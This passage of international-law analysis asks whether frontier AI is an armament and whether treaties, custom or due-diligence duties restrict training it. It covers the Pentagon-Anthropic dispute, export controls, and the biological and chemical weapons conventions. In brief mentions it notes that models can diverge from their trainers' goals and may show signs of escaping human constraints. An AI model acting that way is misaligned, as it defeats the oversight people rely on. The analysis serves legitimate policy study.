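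But somebody has to decide what the principles require. In the weapons and zeroing cases, a tribunal with jurisdiction decided, and it had detailed rules to extend. State B may have no such tribunal or rules. If it could fill the gap by itself, it might declare State A's programme contrary to the interests of humanity while continuing its own, and State A could do the same.

Judges who fill gaps can also lose the support of governments. The United States regarded the zeroing rulings as judicial overreach, which was one reason it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. The Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019. A court that derived a ban on frontier AI from general principles, against the wishes of the states building such systems, would run the same risk.

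## Is frontier AI an armament?

If State A cites paragraph 269 of the Nicaragua judgment to defend its training run, State B can reply that the paragraph concerns a state's "level of armaments" and that a language model is not an armament. State A would then have to show either that frontier AI is an armament or that the Court's reasoning extends to other sources of national power.

International law has no general definition of armaments, and the Court did not need one in 1986 because the complaint was about an ordinary army. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments report their arms transfers, has categories for tanks, warships and missiles but none for software. The lack of a software category is weak evidence against State A, because the Register leaves out nuclear warheads too.

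Export control lists are more useful. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agree on which exports to control. They keep one list for munitions and another for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The group's *Munitions List* (2022) includes software "specially designed or modified for the conduct of military offensive cyber operations". The members added this entry in December 2019, according to the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik. They therefore accept that software alone can be a munition. The list also includes nuclear reactors, but only those specially designed for military use. Both entries depend on what the item was designed to do, regardless of how much harm it could cause.

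By that test, most frontier models are not munitions, because their developers train them for almost any task. The list is not binding and deals only with exports, so a court could define armaments more broadly.

### Military use and cyber capability

Armed forces already use frontier models. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a family of models developed by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists this among the undisputed facts. Anthropic also supplies national security users with dedicated models called Claude Gov. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In April, an appeals court wrote that the Pentagon had used Claude in "various military operations", in an order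 excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Cyber capability brings a model closest to being a weapon. A model that can find a flaw in a power company's software and write the code to exploit it can do damage without anyone building anything else. One possible "superweapon" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. They think comparisons with electricity or the printing press understate the danger, and prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology.

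A general model might do this kind of damage even if nobody designed it as a weapon. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. A state could make the same complaints about a chemical manufacturer. Such complaints may show that a model is dangerous, but that is not enough to make it an armament.

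### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met the company, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk.

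State A's lawyers could argue that governments do not treat ordinary office software this way. When the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label in April, it said the dispute was over "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

But neither of Hegseth's threats depended on Claude being a weapon. The US government used the Defense Production Act to obtain ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic and to speed up baby formula production in 2022. The supply chain laws apply to ordinary information technology. The episode is good evidence that Washington considers frontier AI strategically valuable, but it considers fuel and steel strategically valuable too.

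Some facts count against State A. Anthropic's restrictions on military use existed only in the contract, because the company could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon therefore largely decided whether Claude helped draft a report or plan an attack. A court looking for an armament would more naturally point to the targeting or cyber system an army had built around the model.

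The lawsuits are unlikely to settle whether Claude is a weapon, because the judges can decide whom the Pentagon may exclude as a supplier, and for what reasons, without answering that question. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that in September the Washington appeals court upheld a separate designation under another statute by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

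### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. According to the state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the proposal would ban exporting the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government affairs. Exports of other important large models would be restricted.

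The Chinese government sees a security interest in these models, but the catalogue is not an arms list. The draft also covers solar cells and gene technology, and China controls arms exports under separate regulations. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine management of technology trade, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

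The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so foreign customers could keep using a restricted model over the internet. A government that regarded the model as a weapon would be unlikely to allow this. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, but this is weaker evidence because the Wassenaar munitions list also exempts technology in the public domain.

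National labels are imperfect evidence because governments choose them partly for commercial reasons. The United States classified strong encryption software as a munition until 1996, then moved commercial encryption to its civilian control list. Businesses needed to sell encryption abroad, though it was no less useful to armies than before.

### A product with a billion users

AI's range of uses is a better reason to exclude it from the category of armaments than the fact that private companies develop most of the leading models, since private companies also make missiles. More than a billion people use AI. If every frontier model were an armament, a state's level of armaments would rise whenever one of its companies released a better chatbot. In paragraph 269, the Court was responding to a complaint about soldiers and weapons, and reading the paragraph to cover a country's general software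 industry would be a large step.

Danger alone does not make something an armament either. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, describes a narrow "weaponization" of AI, the development of autonomous weapon systems, and a broad one, a general AI or superintelligence that might threaten humanity. The broad sense suits an argument for regulation better than it suits paragraph 269, because a state holds armaments to use against an enemy. A model that nobody can control also endangers its owner, and a court would more naturally treat it like a failing reactor than like an armament.

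### Uranium enrichment

The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium to the roughly 5 per cent needed for a power station or the roughly 90 per cent typical of a bomb. International law regulates enrichment plants through a bargain rather than treating them as weapons. Chesterman traces the bargain's origins to the first years after the Second World War. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed putting all atomic power under one international organisation, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested spreading peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed four years later.

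Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave this bargain its present form, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment, and governments disagree about whether the right includes it. Iran has long insisted that it does, and the United States has denied it. In December 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and in 2015 Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent for fifteen years.

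This history gives State A some support. Other governments feared that Iran's centrifuges would lead to a bomb, but they based the limits on the treaty, a Council decision and a negotiated deal, not on a general rule against technology with military potential. However, State A cannot claim an equivalent of Article IV, because states have made no such bargain over AI. Chesterman proposes one, with an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to supervise it.

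The comparison with uranium enrichment also has technical limits. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but there is no comparable threshold at which a model becomes military. Engineers must also turn enriched uranium into a weapon before it can be used as one, while a model with strong cyber skills could attack a network as it is.

### States' cyber tools

Some governments stockpile software flaws and the code to exploit them, and no general treaty forbids this. In 2017 hackers leaked EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Within weeks the WannaCry attack used it to spread worldwide and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

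Smith's comparison suits a tool made for breaking into other people's computers. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack and objected to the use of the tool, not to the American agency's possession of it. This is only modest evidence that possession was lawful, since neither government had any reason to condemn the stockpile. But it is consistent with the Munitions List, which classifies purpose-built military cyber software as arms without banning it.

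### Weapons review under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes a duty while a weapon is still under development. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Reviewers look at how the state expects to use the weapon. They might find, for example, that the state could lawfully use a cyber model to disable a military radar network, but not if the model would spread uncontrollably into hospital networks. The state could then redesign the model or restrict its use. Article 36 does not itself ban developing a weapon that fails the review, and it does not require the state to publish the result.

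Frontier models are hard to review in this way. The California court accepted as undisputed that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when the models act with little human supervision. Tests on one version may therefore not reliably predict how it behaves in the field, and an update could make an earlier review obsolete.

The duty does not bind every major military power. China, Russia, Britain and France are parties to the Protocol, but India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey are not, and the United States signed it without ratifying it. The United States has nevertheless reviewed new weapons since the 1970s as a matter of policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said that the duty arguably applies to all states, because a state must know which weapons are unlawful to avoid using them. Whether customary law requires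 a formal review remains contested, and relatively few governments are known to review weapons systematically.

Article 36 also applies to states, not companies, so a private developer can train a general model without triggering it. A defence ministry that later adopts the model to select targets probably does trigger it, but a ministry that uses the same model for payroll does not.

This creates a risk for State A if it has joined the Protocol. If State A calls its own model an armament to rely on paragraph 269, State B can ask whether State A carried out a review. If it did not, State B may have found the breach it was looking for. But State B would struggle to prove that there was no review, because states usually keep their reviews secret.

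### Three versions of State A's model

If State A's defence ministry trains a model to break into enemy military networks, paragraph 269 applies directly, because the model has a military owner and purpose. The paragraph's wording is not limited to the weapons of 1986. The word "level" is harder to apply. State A can easily copy the model, so a limit on the number of copies would do little to limit its armaments. A workable limit would more likely cap the model's abilities or the chips that run it.

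If a company in State A instead trains a general-purpose model for public sale, paragraph 269 applies by analogy at most. The Court wrote that the only limits on a state's armaments are those the state has accepted, but it did not examine the rules on civilian industry. Even if no rule stops a state from owning weapons, it does not follow that no rule can stop it from hosting a less warlike technology. A chemical plant is less warlike than a missile, yet its host state may owe its neighbours duties that have nothing to do with arms.

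The analogy works better against some complaints than others. If State B objects that the company's model could strengthen State A's army, State A can answer that even an actual increase in its weapons would be lawful unless it had accepted a rule against it. If State B fears that the model will escape and damage its banks, State A cannot rely on paragraph 269. If the defence ministry later adapts the model for cyberattacks, the paragraph applies directly to the adapted system.

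The third version is a model that a company trains to automate AI research, including the design of its own successors. State B may find this version the most alarming, because it could give State A a lead that others could not close. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as "not merely a new weapon" but a way to speed up all future military innovation. This explains why the model matters strategically, and also why paragraph 269 does not apply to it. That paragraph concerns the level of armaments, which is what a state has at a given time. The model changes how fast the state can add to that level, as a good engineering school also does, though more slowly.

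The answer changes if the defence ministry builds the research model specifically to design cyberweapons, because the model would then resemble an arms factory. The Munitions List includes equipment specially designed to produce listed weapons, and software specially designed to develop listed software. Paragraph 269 would then apply by analogy, because limiting arms factories indirectly limits arms.

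### What the label changes

State A can also argue that the International Court of Justice's reasoning was not limited to weapons. When the Court dismissed the complaint about Nicaragua's alliances, it set aside their effect on "regional or international political-military balances" and asked only whether a rule forbade them. An alliance can alter the balance of power more than a new tank division can, so the Court's treatment of alliances supports extending its method to AI. But this is only the general argument that there is no breach without a rule, which State A can make without calling its model an armament.

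State B also loses little if State A's model counts as an armament, because paragraph 269 covers the arms a state holds and does not excuse dangerous conduct with them. Any duty of care State A owes its neighbours is the same whether the model is a weapon or a product.

Whether frontier AI counts as an armament could matter if a customary rule against certain training runs developed while State A stayed silent. The literal reading of paragraph 269 would then exempt State A only if the model were an armament. That reading is doubtful even for ordinary weapons, so State A would be unwise to rely on it.

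Calling frontier AI an armament also weakens the case for protecting it in wartime. An enemy may attack weapons because they are military objectives, whereas a civilian datacentre is protected unless its military use or purpose makes it a target. State A therefore has little to gain from invoking paragraph 269 for a commercial model.

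## Does any existing treaty or custom forbid building frontier AI?

No treaty in force bans building frontier AI, and there is little sign of a customary rule against it. But State B's lawyers have to check each instrument, because two weapons treaties outlaw some projects a frontier model could be used for, and other texts regulate parts of its development.

### The Council of Europe convention

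The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, for signature. The treaty requires parties to keep activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from design to retirement, so it appears to include training.

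Article 3 excludes most of what State B would need the convention to cover. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence falls outside it altogether (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention also does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", such as a model in training.

The research exclusion has an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. State B might invoke it if State A's developers gave an unfinished model access to the internet and the model could disable a hospital. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds that if a system is released after research, its design and development should in principle comply too. A release could therefore bring earlier training decisions under the convention, although the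 report is not an authoritative interpretation. The drafters also kept dual-use systems within the convention insofar as they serve purposes other than national security. State A could not exempt a model sold to the public just because its army uses it too.

Where the convention does apply, it mostly requires states to manage risk by identifying and reducing threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law and, where appropriate, having systems tested before first use. Article 16 mentions a ban only in requiring each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on certain uses if it considers them incompatible with those values. State A would make that assessment itself, and training a model is not obviously a use of it.

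The convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) listed 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The European Union, which is not a member state, ratified in May 2026. That was still the only ratification on 23 October, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Because the convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, it cannot enter into force before February 2027.

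A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. This duty would do little for State B, since a signatory can hardly defeat the convention's purpose by doing research that the convention does not cover.

### The EU AI Act

When the European Union ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the rules to companies through its AI Act of 2024. The declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It does not mention companies that only develop them.

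The AI Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not ban building a powerful general-purpose model. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations in a training run. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the resulting duties as model evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reporting. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The Act therefore affects training but allows a company that complies to go ahead.

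The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. According to an EU document on EU Monitor, it also excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security, whatever type of organisation is involved.

EU law binds the 27 member states and companies that sell into their market, including American and Chinese ones. If a company in State A broke the Act, the Commission could fine the company, but that alone would not mean State A had breached an obligation to State B. If both states are EU members and State A itself fails to carry out the Act, State B could sue it in the EU's Court of Justice. State B could not respond by suspending its own EU obligations, because the court ruled out such self-help between members in 1964.

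### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193. Neither mentions AI, but both can apply to it because they define weapons by purpose. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, which enforces it, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Sundaram, in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, concludes that the use of AI is "immaterial" to whether the conventions apply.

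In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed their drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had no prohibited purpose, since they made none of the molecules and published the result as a warning. But a military laboratory that used the same software to choose a nerve agent for production would be helping to develop a chemical weapon, which the convention forbids.

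If State A's defence ministry trained a model to design a virus for an attack, State B would have a strong claim. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention undertook "never in any circumstances" to develop such weapons (quoted on UNODA's page). State A might answer that it had only done research, which Article I does not expressly ban, and that no virus yet existed. This defence would weaken as the project moved from general biology towards a usable agent.

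The bans on biological and chemical weapons are much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that such models can provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Major developers released some recent models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. But the same knowledge is useful in medicine, and a company that trains a model to answer chemistry questions has not acquired a toxic chemical or a device for spreading one. Nor does the company have a prohibited purpose merely because the model could help someone poison people.

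State A's later conduct could still break the rules. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, forbids a party to assist anyone "in any way" in a prohibited activity. State A would probably breach this if it gave a model to an armed group that it knew was making sarin. Merely allowing a company to sell the model probably does not count as assistance. If assistance required no knowledge of the buyer's plans, a state could also breach the convention by letting universities teach chemistry.

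Both conventions also require states to stop people on their territory from making the weapons. State B could argue that State A breaches this duty if it lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because nobody can then enforce safeguards on every copy. But State A has some choice about how to prevent the weapons, and it could reply that it controls laboratories and orders of synthetic DNA instead.

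Officials and experts who work on the conventions have mostly treated AI as something to monitor. In a report to the OPCW (2026), scientific advisers warned that AI could reduce the skill and time needed to design toxic chemicals. They recommended continued monitoring, contact with companies that sell chemical-synthesis software, and a list of warning signs such as unusual queries. The advisers cannot settle what the convention means, but their report gives State B little reason to think the convention already bans such software.

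Negotiators on the Biological Weapons Convention are further from agreement. At a session in Geneva in August 2026, their working group's chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited reports of viruses designed with AI and warned of a gap between advancing capabilities and the ability to prevent their misuse. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions. The group's draft report would create a mechanism for reviewing new science. The last scheduled session opens on 7 December, before a review conference in 2027.

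The convention also has no verification system, since talks on one collapsed in 2001. A model's legality under the convention depends on its owner's purpose, and State B would have no inspectors to help it find out what that purpose was.

*Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a competition paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that technology is outpacing the convention and leaving an "accountability vacuum". It proposes expanding the definition of biological weapons to include damage to infrastructure and threats that combine cyber and biological means. Even that expansion would concern weapons and attacks, so it would not stop a company from training a general model.

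### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2019 they endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these systems. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026.

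No protocol on autonomous weapons binds any state yet. Any protocol that process produces would take effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and only for the states that accept it.

The discussions have also covered a narrower subject than frontier AI, namely weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments favour banning those that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and regulating the rest. Under such a rule, State A might have to stop connecting a model to an armed drone that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it could still train the model.

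### General Assembly resolutions and other soft law

UN General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind states, though they can be evidence of *opinio juris*. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, proposed by the United States, without a vote. It called on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This is the closest the resolution comes to a prohibition, and it concerns use rather than development. The resolution covers only civilian AI, and much of it encourages states to spread AI's benefits.

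In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal, again without a vote, to help developing countries build AI capacity. Within four months, the two leading AI powers had each sponsored a resolution promoting the technology. These texts offer little evidence of a shared belief that the law forbids developing powerful models.

Resolution 79/62 of December 2024, on autonomous weapons, passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. Its main step was to arrange further consultations. A large majority for talks shows that governments consider the subject important, but a court cannot infer from it which weapons they already regard as illegal.

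The explanatory report to the Council of Europe convention lists other texts its drafters consulted, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. These are not binding either. The list also includes the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

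The Bletchley Declaration is more useful to State B as evidence of danger than as a source of duties. The support of 28 countries helps State B, but Shahabuddeen's argument about annihilation relied partly on a text the whole General Assembly had adopted by consensus. The Bletchley signatories responded to the risk by promising to study it and co-operate, and several continued to host the companies building the models.

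### Do states behave as if there were a rule?

A customary ban would require both a general practice of abstaining from frontier training and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires states to abstain. There is little evidence of either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, identifies the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development. Both governments openly allow this development.

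Other governments pay for similar work. The United Arab Emirates financed the Falcon family of models through a state research institute. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national models with public support, and the European Union plans to help fund very large computing centres for training. Most of these projects trail the leading American and Chinese ones, but a government would be unlikely to subsidise an attempt to catch up if it considered building frontier AI illegal.

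Most states train no frontier models, probably because they lack the chips and money. As in the Lotus case, abstaining for such reasons does not establish a duty to abstain.

Protests would be better evidence for State B. Governments have complained about chip exports, stolen data and the use of AI for surveillance, but none is known to have formally protested that another country broke international law simply by training a large model. This silence is some evidence against a prohibition, because companies often announce their models publicly. It is weaker evidence if training is secret or if governments have not yet understood what a model can do. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions on custom, a failure to react counts only if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it.

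National rules follow a similar pattern. China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. The EU's Act and the Council of Europe convention have exclusions for research before release. Legislators in several places therefore considered AI development and chose to regulate AI mainly after release. In Simma's terms, that looks more like toleration than an oversight, at least for ordinary development. Their choice is weaker evidence that they tolerate a training run that threatens people in other countries before the model's release, because the drafters may not have considered that danger.

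State practice is good evidence against a prohibition but poor evidence of a strong permission, because governments seldom claim that international law entitles them to develop AI.

### Official statements in autumn 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

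If that phrase were a legal rule, it could restrict a training run whose model might escape. But China's account appears to describe an aim for the two governments, without defining control or identifying conduct that would violate it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. States can bind themselves orally, but State B would have to prove that both leaders intended a legal commitment. Even then, the commitment would concern military use of AI, and the United States and China would owe it only to each other.

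On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but did not accuse any state of breaking the law. The compact is a proposal for future policy. State B could rely on it later if other governments accept it in binding terms or come to treat its principles as law.

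The strongest warning came from China, where a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Official publications can be evidence of *opinio juris*, and a journal this close to China's leadership deserves attention even though it belongs to the party and not formally to the state. But the essay's claim is about danger, and it would help State B far more if a Chinese official had stated that the law already forbids building such systems and China had stopped building them.

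Trump, by contrast, told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. This too is mainly a statement of policy, since a government can oppose regulation as unwise without taking a view on what the law currently requires.

If a customary limit began to form, a lawyer for the United States would certainly cite Trump's remark, but a general dislike of regulation may not be specific enough to make the country a persistent objector.

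### What the draft bans show

Some researchers have drafted the prohibition that State B is looking for. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), published online to accompany a 2025 book on superintelligence, provides that each party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would also ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, and any later training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

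Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Their agreement would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and exempt smaller ones. To make the limit verifiable, it would prohibit clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. They say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

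Both texts suggest that their writers know of no adequate ban in force. The online draft would create a new agency to administer the limits, and its notes say no such international body exists for AI. Both drafts come from the same circle of researchers, so they are not independent evidence. Neither is an expert legal opinion, and the online draft's writers describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

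More importantly, as Shahabuddeen's genocide example showed, proposing a treaty is weak evidence that custom has no rule on the subject, because treaties often restate existing law. States can also mix old and new rules in one text. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas restates the old freedom of navigation, and its preamble describes its provisions as "generally declaratory of established principles", but Article 11 reversed the collision rule from the Lotus judgment. The treaty's existence alone therefore does not show which of its rules were new.

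The drafts contain details that no customary rule plausibly could, such as a limit of exactly 10^24 FLOP and a requirement to report smaller runs to an agency that does not exist. Developers have also publicly exceeded that limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and the American model gpt-oss-120B about five times. If custom already forbade training on this scale, governments would probably have objected by now.

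The same objection would not apply to a broader customary rule against knowingly building a machine that would destroy humanity. Governments could believe in such a rule and still allow today's models, because they do not think those models are that dangerous. State B would then have to show that State A's model was that dangerous. The online draft avoids this problem with a presumption that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation intends to build superintelligence. States are free to join and so reverse the Lotus presumption for themselves.

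Scholars are already discussing how such a ban might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined a range of arms and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. Most instead regulate how a single state may leave. Finke proposes letting a state withdraw from an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, partly because a new data centre can take as little as four months to build.

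A state that withdrew from such a treaty would be free of the limit unless custom also imposed it. A withdrawal clause therefore suggests that the treaty itself creates the duty, but this evidence is not conclusive either. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets parties withdraw, but customary law would still ban a state that left from using chemical weapons.

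## Do general duties limit AI development without naming it?

In *Lotus* the Permanent Court referred to "prohibitive rules" without requiring them to name the activity they prohibit. State B can therefore have a case even if it finds no AI treaty. Its best remaining argument is the duty to prevent transboundary harm, a customary rule that requires a state to use due diligence so that activities under its control do not cause significant harm beyond its borders. Courts developed the rule in disputes over smoke, naval mines and paper pulp, so State B has to show what the rule requires and that it covers a training run.

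### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, where "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct but let the smelter stay open with limits on its emissions.

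In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This duty is similar to the rule on fumes and covers many more kinds of harm, but it applies only if the state knows, or ought to know, about the acts.

Argentina later sued Uruguay for authorising pulp mills on the river between them. In 2010, the ICJ said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. It also said that a state does not show due diligence if it fails to assess in advance a project that may do serious damage across a border. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform Argentina before authorising the mills. But Argentina had not proved the pollution, and the Court refused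 to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay, so the one mill that had opened kept running.

The International Court of Justice (2025) gave the fullest account of the duty in its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. The General Assembly had asked the Court what states must do about greenhouse gases. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they often clarify law that is, as Foster (2025) points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*.

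The Court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct damage from one country to another, and not a global process with many causes. It reasoned that states must prevent significant harm to the environment, and that this duty covers the climate system because the climate system is part of the environment. It did not first look for a separate custom on greenhouse gases. State B can use the same method. If the duty already covers hazardous activities in general, State B needs to show only that a training run is such an activity, not that states have a settled practice on AI. That is harder to show than that the climate is part of the environment, which nobody doubts.

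### What due diligence requires

The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no damage has occurred. In paragraph 275 of the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that whether a risk is significant depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The greater the likelihood and severity, the more care the state must take. A small chance of a catastrophe can therefore trigger the duty, which matters for AI because many people who fear a loss of control do not consider it probable.

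The Court expects a lot of effort from states under due diligence, but does not require them to guarantee the result. A state needs laws, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them, and must be vigilant in making them work. It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, and it should use readily available technology that would reduce the risk. Wealthy states with capable institutions must do more than poor ones, and the standard rises as knowledge improves.

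Some of these steps are procedural. The state must assess the risks of a dangerous activity, and sometimes it must also notify and consult the states that the activity might affect. The Court treated the environmental impact assessment required for industrial projects as part of a more general requirement to assess environmental risks. It left each state to decide what an assessment should contain, based on the size of the project and the harm it might do.

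The rules also have to cover private operators. Foster calls this the opinion's "golden thread" and quotes the Court's statement that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit companies' emissions. State B could therefore rely on State A's own failure to regulate, without having to attribute the company's training run to State A.

State B should be more careful in citing the opinion's "stringent" standard of care for the climate, which the Court adopted partly because the science had "indisputably established" the risk. The risk of losing control of an AI model has not been established that firmly. But the Court also held that a state fails to show due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". State B can more safely cite that passage, although it supports a duty to investigate and take precautions more clearly than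 a duty to stop.

### Do treaties on a subject displace the general duty?

Several participants in the climate case, including the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, argued that the climate treaties were the only law that applied. They said states had negotiated a careful compromise that a general duty would upset. Lawyers call this the *lex specialis* argument, after the maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one.

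The Court rejected this argument in paragraphs 162 to 171. A specific rule displaces a general one only if the two are actually inconsistent or if the states that made the specific rule intended to exclude the general one. The Court found neither in the climate treaties. The parties knew about the customary duty when they negotiated and could have excluded it.

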